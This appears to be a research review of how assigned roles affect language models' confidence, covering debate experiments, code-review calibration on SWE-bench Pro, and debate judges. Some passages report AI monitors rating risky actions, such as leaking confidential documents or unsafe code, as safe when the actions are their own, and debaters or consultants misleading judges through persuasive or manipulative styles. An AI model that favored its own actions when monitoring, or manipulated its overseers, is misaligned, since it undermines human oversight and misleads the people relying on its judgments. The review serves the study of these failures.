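However, the instructions for the public condition in the paper's appendix include the statement that the odds are even, while the main text describes the condition without it. If the debaters saw that statement, they should be compared with the copies that bet privately after seeing it. Public betting would then have raised the opening mean by 13.5 points and the closing mean by 17. The experiment can't show whether betting publicly matters until it is clear which instructions the models received.

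### General overconfidence or an effect of the side

A debater might overrate its chances because it favors its assigned side, or because it overrates whatever outcome a question mentions or anything it has written itself. Any of these three biases would push the two debaters' estimates to a total above 100%, but only the first depends on which side the debater has to defend.

The wording of the question probably explains little of the excess. When Cho and Koshiyama tested models without a role, most had totals only 4 to 17 points above 100%. Debaters' totals were 67 points above 100% against a different model and 50 points above against a copy. Wording alone could plausibly explain only the 14-point excess among copies that were told the odds were even.

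Models' tendency to overrate their own text could explain more. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own response and when it appeared in a message from the user, with no opponent and no side to defend. The models were more confident and worse calibrated when the answer appeared as their own. Of the three ways the study measured confidence, even the one that showed the smallest differences gave an expected calibration error that was 9.8 percentage points higher on average for the models' own answers.

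A debater is in a similar position, because its speeches appear in the conversation as its own responses. These accumulate as the debate continues, which could raise its confidence even if it had no particular tendency to favor its side.

Confidence can also rise when models are trying to agree. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect until they settled on an answer. Neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%, and both became much more confident in the answer they agreed on. Some of that increase may have been justified, since the discussion corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. But the models were more likely to change their answer when the other model was more confident, so one model's overconfidence may lead the other to a wrong answer.

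Models can also become less confident under opposition when nobody has told them which side to defend. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models answered questions and then faced repeated attempts to change their minds. Confidence fell step by step in responses where the model eventually gave in, but the model stayed confident in those where it held out. This difference is partly a result of how the researchers grouped the responses, since a model that is about to change its answer is likely to be losing confidence in it.

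Other assigned identities also affect models' judgments, though not always in the model's own favor. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) had models divide goods among several people, and in some versions the model was one of the recipients. It sometimes favored itself and sometimes sacrificed its own share. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) had models rate the relevance of documents while playing different personalities. Models were less overconfident when the assigned personality was neurotic or not very conscientious. An assigned personality can therefore change a model's calibration even when the model has nothing to win.

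*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured models' beliefs before they debated subjective questions and found that they argued more persuasively for positions they already held. A debater assigned a position it rejects may therefore be less likely to win, in which case it should bet less. Researchers who compare the two sides' forecasts need to balance this effect by having each model argue both sides of every motion.

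Prasad and Nguyen did not publish the bets separately for proposition and opposition, so readers cannot tell whether attacking a motion biases a debater more than defending it. They also did not have a neutral copy read the speeches and estimate the proposition's chance of winning, so it is unclear how much of the 50-point disagreement between copies came from having a side and how much from having written half of the speeches. Developers have since replaced all ten models with much stronger ones, which may bet differently.

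### What reduced the overconfidence

Telling the copies that the odds were even had the largest effect, with a mean opening bet of 50.0%. But the models may have repeated the number they were given, and their bets still rose to 57.1%. In a separate run with four rounds, the mean rose from 49.7% to 58.6%. This remedy is also of little use in a safety test, where people ask models for the odds because nobody knows them.

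Prasad and Nguyen also tried a prompt that told debaters to consider why their opponent could win. Mean confidence rose by only 3.05 points, from 67.03% to 70.08%, compared with 10 or 11 points in most of the main conditions. But it was already 17 points too high at the start, and was 20 points too high by the end. The prompt seems to have slowed the rise in confidence without removing the initial overconfidence.

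Training is another option. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to reward models for stating high confidence when they are right and low confidence when they are wrong, then training them to take account of one another's confidence. These debaters are all looking for the correct answer, so accurate confidence helps them. If a model has to defend an assigned side and its training also rewards winning, that reward could conflict with the one for accurate confidence.

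### Confidence when proposing and when criticizing

A model's confidence may also be more informative in one role than in another. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of models that discussed how to grade student essays. One model used evidence from the essay to argue for a range of scores, and the other looked for weaknesses in that argument. GPT-4o-mini played both roles.

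Keramati and colleagues used the probability that a model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. This probability is high when the next token is easy to predict. They did not ask either model for a forecast. GPT-5-mini then read each argument, scored its quality and flagged serious failures, such as invented evidence or a contradiction.

The proposer's token probabilities revealed these failures better than the critic's did, with an AUROC of 0.804 compared with 0.634. The proposer's confidence also correlated more strongly with the judge's quality scores, at 0.335 on average compared with 0.177 for the critic.

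The critic's token probabilities were also lower, by about 0.05 through the middle of its responses. This does not mean that the critic thought it was less likely to be right, because there may be more ways to criticize an argument than to continue one, which would make each word harder to predict. The critic also read different text, since it saw the proposer's argument before writing its own.

The results are preliminary because they cover two sets of essays and a model judge, GPT-5-mini, decided what counted as a failure. If the judge recognized bad proposals more reliably than bad criticisms, the critic's confidence would look less informative than it was. Keramati and colleagues also tried many ways of summarizing the token probabilities and reported the strongest result for each role, which probably makes both results look better than they would on new essays.

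A single confidence threshold might therefore not work equally well for every role in a safety test. Testers who check only low-confidence arguments might catch most of the proposer's serious failures but miss many of the critic's.

### A skeptic and an advocate with the same evidence

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, assigned three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert, and gave them the same claims and evidence. The skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the expert checked whether the evidence covered every part of the claim. Each decided whether the evidence supported the claim and stated its confidence in that verdict. They then read one another's arguments and could revise their answers.

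The 1,950 claims came from six test sets with known answers. The models' confidence after the discussion correlated at 0.69 with their confidence beforehand, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. They were right 62.9% of the time when their confidence was between 60% and 70%, but only about 58% of the time when it was at least 90%.

The discussion made confidence slightly better at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.606. But most second-round arguments repeated points from the first round, and none of the models could bring in new evidence.

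Ji combined the confidence figures of all three roles, so they don't show whether the advocate was more confident than the skeptic. The individual answers would make that comparison simple. An answer of "supported" with 80% confidence means about an 80% chance that the claim is supported, while "not supported" with 80% confidence means about a 20% chance. Averaging these probabilities by role would measure how far the skeptic and the advocate disagreed about whether the claims were supported.

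Ji compared the roles' errors using a correlation that equals 1 if two roles are wrong on exactly the same claims and 0 if their errors are unrelated. For the skeptic and the advocate, the correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 across test sets. Where it was close to 1, the opposed instructions made almost no difference to which claims the models got wrong. The advocate's and the expert's errors were more alike, with a correlation of at least 0.67 on every test set.

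The order in which the roles spoke also influenced the panel. It leaned toward finding claims unsupported when the skeptic spoke first, and toward finding them supported when the advocate spoke first. Accuracy differed by 1.6 to 8 percentage points between the best and worst orders.

Ji then tested whether rewording the role instructions would help. The most successful version told the skeptic not to reject valid paraphrases, and to answer "not supported" when support was missing instead of declining to decide. On 120 new claims, the panel got seven more right and no additional ones wrong. It had previously declined to answer all seven. The panel failed to get another 49 claims right under any version of the instructions. Changing the skeptic's role seems to have made the panel more likely to give an answer, without improving its ability to read the evidence. Since Ji tested seven alternatives,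 even the gain of seven claims could be due to chance.

### Which facts each side includes

An advocate can also affect a forecast by choosing what the forecaster reads. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had o1 and Llama 3.3 summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. For each criminal case, the models wrote one summary as a judge, one as a prosecutor, one as a defense attorney and one with no role.

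Other models listed the facts and legal reasoning in each decision, labeled them as favorable or unfavorable to the defense, and checked which ones each summary included. The table shows the share of favorable items included minus the share of unfavorable items included, in percentage points, using GPT-4o's labels. A positive number means the summary leaned toward the defense.

| Role in the prompt | Facts | Legal reasoning |
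|---|---|---|
| Defense attorney | +1.2 | −2.5 |
| No role | +4.7 | −4.4 |
| Judge | +2.6 | −7.1 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 | −9.3 |

On legal reasoning, the defense attorney's summaries favored the defense most and the prosecutor's favored it least, as one would expect. On facts, however, the summaries written with no role favored the defense more than the defense attorney's did. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between the combinations of models that Cho and colleagues used.

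Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much clearer difference when they read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged that all of o1's defense summaries in criminal cases favored the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The readers may have noticed differences in emphasis or tone that a list of included facts does not show.

Much of this difference could come from the models following instructions. Under the prompt, the defense attorney had to present arguments for the client and rebut the other side, while the prosecutor had to consider evidence both for and against guilt, as Swiss law requires. The study therefore cannot show that a role makes a model misjudge a case. Still, two people who each read a different one of these summaries might estimate different chances of a conviction.

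*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports that models playing lawyers reduce a bias toward guilty verdicts in predicting judgments. A smaller bias does not by itself show that a system is better at telling the guilty from the innocent, because a system that became more willing to acquit everyone would also predict fewer guilty verdicts.

### Systems that include all three roles

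Several systems from 2026 include an attacker, a defender and a judge, or close equivalents, but their published results don't include forecasts of the same event from all three roles. *ACEA* (2026) is an arena in which one model attacks a target, another defends it and a third decides whether the attack worked, so no model scores its own side. The paper reports attack success rates over 30 rounds for each combination of defense and target. Asking all three models to estimate the attack's chance of success before each round would provide most of the missing data.

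*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) came closer to holding information constant. An advocate and a challenger read the same evidence and proposed quotations for or against a claim. An auditor then decided what each quotation established, without knowing who had proposed it or what the proposer thought it showed. A fixed rule turned the auditor's decisions into a verdict.

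When Pavlíček and colleagues changed which models filled the roles, the outcome depended on the auditor's model and hardly at all on the models that proposed the quotations. This suggests that a bias in the auditor would affect the verdict more than a bias in either advocate, at least when the auditor is not told which side each advocate is arguing. The system gives verdicts instead of probabilities, and it abstained on almost half of the 300 claims.

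An experiment that adds forecasts to such a system would also have to check that the models play their roles, since two roles might give similar forecasts only because one model ignored its instructions. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes one way to do this. Models analyzed political statements as critical, balanced or charitable readers, and a separate model classified each analysis as trying to legitimize the statement's position, delegitimize it or stay neutral.

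## Experiments in which a model reviews as author, neutral reader or fault-finder

The models in these debates could have become more confident because they had a side to defend or because they had written half the speeches. Experiments on reviewing can separate these two causes. A model can review work it has just done, work someone else gives it, or work in which it has been told to find faults. Most of these experiments use computer code, because tests can check objectively whether it works.

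### Estimates of success on 100 coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Each requires changes to an existing program, averaging 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and hidden tests determined which of their patches worked.

Other copies of the same models then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing program. Ordinary reviewers also saw the finished patch and judged whether it was correct. Bug-finding reviewers saw the same patch but were told to look for flaws before giving an estimate. None could run the tests.

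| Model | Actual success rate | Mean estimate before the work | Mean estimate, ordinary review | Mean estimate, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate was far too high, including those of the bug-finders. The ordinary reviewers could also barely tell good patches from bad ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). Copies that had not seen a patch did slightly better with all three models (0.53 to 0.64), but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

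Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident and leads it to give less weight to the difficulty of the task. In one case, a copy of the model that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on a detail that was hard to know without an outside reference. The ordinary reviewer saw a tidy patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

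### What the instruction to find bugs added

All three models were less overconfident when they reviewed as bug-finders. Ordinary reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the patches that failed, compared with 45% for bug-finders. Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on patches that worked and on patches that failed, to see whether looking for bugs lowered all estimates equally or helped the models tell the two groups apart.

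| Model | ECE, ordinary → bug-finding | AUROC, ordinary → bug-finding | Mean fall on working patches | Mean fall on failing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

The instruction to find bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost equally for good and bad patches, so it made the model more pessimistic without helping it identify the bad ones. Recalibrating the ordinary reviewer's estimates with Platt scaling reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finder.

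That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of recalibration, because the bug-finder's estimates could have gone through the same correction. The AUROC is the better evidence, and it did not improve.

Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failing patches than on successful ones, as would be expected if the instruction helped the models distinguish between them. However, Gemini had only 22 successes and Claude only 27. If the instruction had the same effect on both kinds of patch, differences at least this large would still arise about 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Claude.

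In one case, the bug-finder gave a lower estimate because it had found a real flaw. A patch was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer saw that the patch added the identifier to the list of data to fetch, and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finder followed the data further and noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

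The bug-finders also took more steps, averaging 23.4 per patch compared with 12.7 for ordinary reviewers, and cost more than twice as much. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the extra steps, and a neutral reviewer told to take 23 steps might have found the same problem.

Even the bug-finders' estimates did worse than always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Their scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude.

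### Why pessimism looks accurate when success is rare

Most attempts at these tasks failed, so almost anything that lowered the estimates would have improved their calibration. Suppose an ordinary reviewer gives every patch a 75% chance of working and a fault-finder gives every patch 60%. The fault-finder is better calibrated, even though neither reviewer can tell good patches from bad ones.

| Patches that work | Ordinary reviewer (75%) | Fault-finder (60%) | Brier score, ordinary | Brier score, fault-finder |
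|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 45 points too high | 30 points too high | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 80 of 100 | 5 points too low | 20 points too low | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The fault-finder looks more accurate than the ordinary reviewer on the hard tasks and less accurate on the easy ones, although it has no more information in either case. Their estimates are equally far from the actual success rate when that rate is 67.5%, halfway between the two.

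The same calculation with the real averages puts the halfway point at 67% for GPT-5.2-Codex, about 70% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54% for Claude Opus 4.5. On a set of tasks where the share of working patches was above a model's halfway point, the bug-finding reviewers' average would be further from the truth than the ordinary reviewers'. This assumes that the estimates would stay the same on easier tasks, but they would probably rise somewhat.

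Another part of the experiment shows that pessimism alone can improve calibration. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates when a quarter, half and three quarters of the work was done. Claude's mean estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 63% to 47%. The estimates fell about as much on attempts that would succeed as on attempts that would fail. At the point where each model was best calibrated, its ECE was 0.19, lower than either model achieved with bug-finding, but its AUROC was close to guessing (0.52 for Claude and 0.53 for GPT).

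In a safety test, a defender told to look for holes in its own safeguards would probably raise its estimate of an attack's chance of success. It would then look well calibrated against attacks that usually work, but not against those that usually fail. To judge the instruction fairly, testers would need to try it against attacks with a range of success rates, or rely on AUROC.

### The cost when more of the work is correct

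Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested models on sets of programs, half of them correct. One set contained 164 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a version with a bug. The simplest prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. The longest also told the model, if it answered no, to explain why and fix the program.

| Model and prompt | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
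|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict, explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |

With the longer prompt, GPT-4o accepted four fewer buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. At these error rates, GPT-4o would make fewer mistakes with the longer prompt only if fewer than about 5% of the programs were correct. For Claude the figure is about 16%. A reviewer might still prefer the longer prompt if accepting a bug does much more damage than rejecting good code.

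The longer prompt contained no instruction to assume a fault. The models had to give the verdict first, so their written explanations could not have influenced it. The instruction to justify and repair a fault afterwards seems to have been enough to make them report one. When Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for rejecting correct programs, nearly half were claims of a logic error, and another 14% were requirements that the model had made up.

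The effect varied by model. Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs when it had to give an explanation (31.1% instead of 35.9%), but more when it also had to offer a fix (48.8%).

These were yes/no verdicts, which can change even if the underlying probability does not. A reviewer that refuses to approve a patch may be applying a stricter standard instead of giving the patch a lower chance of working. In a pilot by Cho and Koshiyama, GPT-5.4 answered differently when asked for recommendations instead of probabilities. Its probabilities of good and bad outcomes added up to 10 points more than 100, while its ratings of how strongly it recommended acting and not acting, on the same 0–100 scale, added up to 37 points less than 100. The shortfall is not necessarily inconsistent, because recommendations do not have to add up to 100.

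A list of possible faults can have a similar effect to an instruction to find them. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave reviewers a patch with or without an organized summary of the evidence. The summary included things that might be missing, but nobody had checked whether they were. With the patch alone, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective patches and rejected almost no correct ones. With the summary, it caught 91% but also rejected 86% of the correct patches. It rejected many more patches without getting better at telling defective ones from correct ones, although this comparison used only 32 patches.

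Conclusive evidence helped most reviewers. When Guo and colleagues included the results of the official tests, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer correct patches than they had with the unchecked summary. GPT-4.1 judged all 122 patches in the final test correctly. However, the official tests also defined which patches were correct, so this result shows only that a reviewer can use a reliable answer when it has one. Without the official tests, a system that generated its own tests and ran automatic checks still rejected 66% of the correct patches.

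Telling a model to find faults is therefore a limited remedy for overconfidence. It can help if the model finds something it can verify, such as the missing book identifier. Otherwise it may only lower the estimates, which recalibration can do without the extra work.

### Reviewing as the author

In the experiments so far, the reviewers had not written the work they reviewed, or at least had no record of doing so. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reviewer has written the work. Ten models rated the correctness or risk of actions, such as code patches and uses of email and other software, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.

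In the baseline condition, the action to be rated appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In a second condition, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same response. Models tended to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own.

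For code patches, the researchers could compare the ratings with test results. Authorship raised the ratings more for patches that failed than for patches that worked, which made the ratings worse at separating the two. The AUROC fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.92 when the patch was the model's own earlier message and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response.

The baseline of 0.99 is much higher than any figure in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. The tasks in this experiment came from an older version of SWE-bench and may have been easier to judge, so the drop between conditions is more informative than the level in any one condition.

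The shift was sometimes extreme for risky actions. In a simulated office, one model rated some disclosures of confidential documents 9 or 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when they appeared as its own actions. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In one test with unsafe code, models were five times more likely to approve a patch when it was their own. Letting one of the models reason longer before answering had no consistent effect.

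The bias was much weaker when the researchers put another model's code into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it, and the AUROC in the main test stayed at 0.99. Seven of the ten models rated essays they had not written more harshly when the essays appeared as their own. Whether the model actually produced the work seems to matter, perhaps because a model finds its own writing familiar. Testers who check a monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the bias.

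These ratings cannot show how far a probability would move. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured that directly, mostly with a small model, Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then could change its answer, with its first answer either visible or hidden behind "xx." The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after correcting those probabilities against known answers.

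The model received no new information after giving its first answer. Its confidence in that answer had an average error of 0.1 points when the answer was hidden, but was 21 points too high when the answer was visible.

Criticism also swayed the model less when it could see its own answer. The researchers sometimes told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other option. When its own answer was hidden, it gave this advice too much weight and its confidence was 30 points too low, compared with 9 points too high when it could see the answer. An author and a neutral reader might therefore respond very differently to the same objection.

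However, Gemma 3 12B is far weaker than current models, and a single visible answer is much simpler than a debate or a patch, so the 21 points may not carry over.

### Self-preference as another explanation

Whatever its role, a model might also rate its own work highly because the work is written in its own style. Researchers call this self-preference. It could affect the SWE-bench Pro results, because each reviewer was a copy of the model that wrote the patch.

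Much of the earlier evidence for self-preference may have another explanation. A model that gets a question wrong is often also bad at judging answers to it, so it may vote for its own wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge favors both about equally, it is misjudging quality rather than favoring itself.

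On one set of questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being the better of the two, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some bias remained, and it was large for a few judges.

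Kaddour and colleagues checked for self-preference by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches also worked more often on the full set of tasks, so GPT's higher ratings of its own work may reflect quality rather than self-preference.

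Averaging over the two reviewers removes the difference in quality between the two models' patches. The mean estimate was 73% for a reviewer's own patches and 71% for the other model's. That leaves about 2 points of self-preference, compared with overconfidence of 38 points for GPT and 55 for Gemini in the main experiment. With only 25 tasks, the 2 points could be due to chance.

Self-preference cannot easily explain the results of Khullar and colleagues either, because the same model rated the same patch in each condition. If the model preferred its own style, that preference should have raised the baseline rating too.

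### Labels, instructions and having acted

A model reviewing as the author differs from a neutral reader in at least three ways. It may be labeled as the author, it may have instructions that come with the role, and it has done the work under review. The label alone usually seems to matter least.

To test the effect of authorship labels, Khullar and colleagues showed models unsafe code patches in a new conversation, labelled either as the model's own work or as another model's. The average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale.

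A larger experiment, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), did detect an effect. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story, such as characters and events, from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. They wrote no new text, so a judge could not recognize its own style. Without labels marking selections as the judge's own or another's, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

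All ten models gave higher scores to a selection labeled "your own selection" than to one labeled as coming from "another language model." The average was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of the selection's actual source.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A difference of 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Chae and colleagues averaged over thousands of ratings, which made a small but consistent effect easier to detect. Judgments about stories may also be easier to sway than judgments about code.

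For probabilities, the effect of a label may be even smaller. Cho and Koshiyama described the same situation as happening to "a person," "you" or "a close friend," and the models' estimates changed by less than 2 points. However, the instructions also told the models that they were outside observers, which may have canceled the effect of "you." The models also had no task on anyone's behalf. The result suggests that changing only the label has little effect, but it does not show that a model acting as attacker or defender would be unbiased.

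A label can matter more when it changes whether a model treats an earlier answer as its own. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiment but told the model that the visible answer had come from a different model. In the original experiment, the model changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see the answer and 33% of the time when it could not. With the new label, the rates were 33% and 31%, so seeing the answer no longer made the model less likely to change it. The repeat measured changes of answer, so it does not show whether the 21 points of extra confidence also disappeared.

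Instructions that give the model something to do have a larger effect than most labels. Telling reviewers to find bugs lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 points on average. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its mean estimate fell by only 3.6 points. The models and tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that a reviewer's task affects its estimates more than a reminder to be objective does.

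In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that merely telling a model its role had substantial effects on how it assigned blame. They showed models records of 200 failed tasks. One prompt told the model to reflect on the failure as the agent that had acted, and another told it to audit the failure from outside. The model then had to say whether the agent or its circumstances were to blame.

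The answer changed with the role in 6% to 39% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. Some of these changes could be random, because models do not always answer the same question the same way. But random changes should go equally often in both directions, and these did not. On failures involving two agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 blamed circumstances when it played the actor and the agent when it played the observer in 31% of cases, and did the reverse in only 8%.

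These cases were ambiguous by design, so a small shift in a model's probability estimate could have been enough to change its forced choice. For example, a model's answer would reverse if its estimate that the agent was at fault fell from 52% to 49%. Li and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so the size of any shift is unknown.

Attackers and defenders in a live safety test usually have the role label, the instructions and the experience of having acted all at once. The direct test described earlier mainly uses recorded attacks and fresh copies of the model, so only its live attacks would show how much confidence comes from having made the attack.

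## Experiments on the judge of a debate

The judge of a debate has no side to defend and wrote none of the speeches, so two likely causes of the debaters' overconfidence don't apply to it. But in many experiments the judge knows only what the debaters choose to show. A neutral judge can still give bad estimates if the debaters hide something important or if something other than the evidence sways the verdict.

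### The first results

In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, human judges heard arguments about a story they had not read. The judges were best calibrated when two people debated.

| Who argued | Sessions | Final verdicts that were right | ECE of final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| A person, as consultant | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4, in a debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
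| GPT-4, as consultant | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Sample size explains a small part of the difference. Even a perfectly calibrated judge gets an ECE above zero when each bin holds few judgments. If the judgments were spread evenly over five bins, such a judge would score about 0.06 over 154 sessions and 0.07 over 96.

Judges who gave an answer at least a 90% chance were overconfident in all four conditions. When they gave a lower chance, they were too cautious in debates between people and overconfident with human consultants.

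The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the arguments. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes in these sessions, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the honest debater could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and the judge did no better with its debates than with its consultancies.

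*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories but had models do all the arguing. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. They were better calibrated in debates, where they tended to be underconfident.

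GPT-4-Turbo was a much worse judge. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers were overconfident in every format, especially consultancy. In some cases it was more than 98% sure of one answer, then more than 98% sure of the other when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Its two estimates for the same answer therefore differed by more than 96 percentage points, even though it had no side in the debate.

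More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues also had the advocates present only quotations from the story, without any argument. The model judge was more accurate with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments seem to have helped the wrong side more than the right one.

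Later work has revised both findings about calibration. Human judges are also often overconfident after a debate. The newest model judges hardly react to the order of the answers, but other irrelevant details still affect them.

### One advocate or two

The judges in these early experiments had no prior opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had opinions about the subject, COVID-19. The researchers recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half with skeptical views, and had them judge 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

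Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. They then spent three rounds questioning either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or a single copy that acted as a consultant; asking questions was optional. At the end, they gave a new answer and confidence. Each format had 448 sessions.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, who became less accurate after hearing a consultant (63.4% to 55.9%). Skeptics improved in both formats, and the difference between the formats was small enough to be due to chance.

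Grouping the consultancies by whether the consultant was right shows what happened.

| Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judges who agreed with it beforehand | Judges who agreed with it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Incorrect | 230 | 39% | 63% |

The consultant won over just over a fifth of the judges both when it was right and when it was wrong, so on average the judges took on the bias of the one advocate they heard. Judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session became 20 points more confident if they heard a consultant and 10 points more confident if they heard a debate.

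The judges' final Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was only slightly better than this baseline after debate and was worse after consultancy.

Lower accuracy explains only 0.03 of this 0.104 gap. A judge who is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.240, while one who is right 70.1% of the time and always reports 70.1% confidence scores 0.210. The rest of the gap comes from how poorly the judges' confidence tracked whether their verdicts were right. They were overconfident in both formats, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

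A simple calculation shows how a second advocate can cancel the first one's bias. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, skillful advocacy triples the odds of the answer the advocate defends, and the evidence in each speech multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 1.5.

| What the judge hears | Odds of the true answer | Judge's probability for the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the advocate for the true answer | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 82% |
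| Only the advocate for the false answer | 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Both | 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 | 69% |

In the debate, the tripling and the division by three cancel, leaving only the evidence. They cancel only if the two sides are equally persuasive. If the advocate for the false answer could multiply that answer's odds by six instead of three, the judge who heard both sides would give the true answer a probability of only 53%.

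### When one side uses a more manipulative style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when only one side uses such an advantage. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to do one of four things: keep returning to the facts the judge heard first, add unnecessary detail, use legal and technical jargon, or rely on a logical fallacy. In some debates they rewrote the side accusing the culprit, and in others the side accusing the innocent suspect.

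The 369 participants each judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but each was based on too few people to rule out chance.

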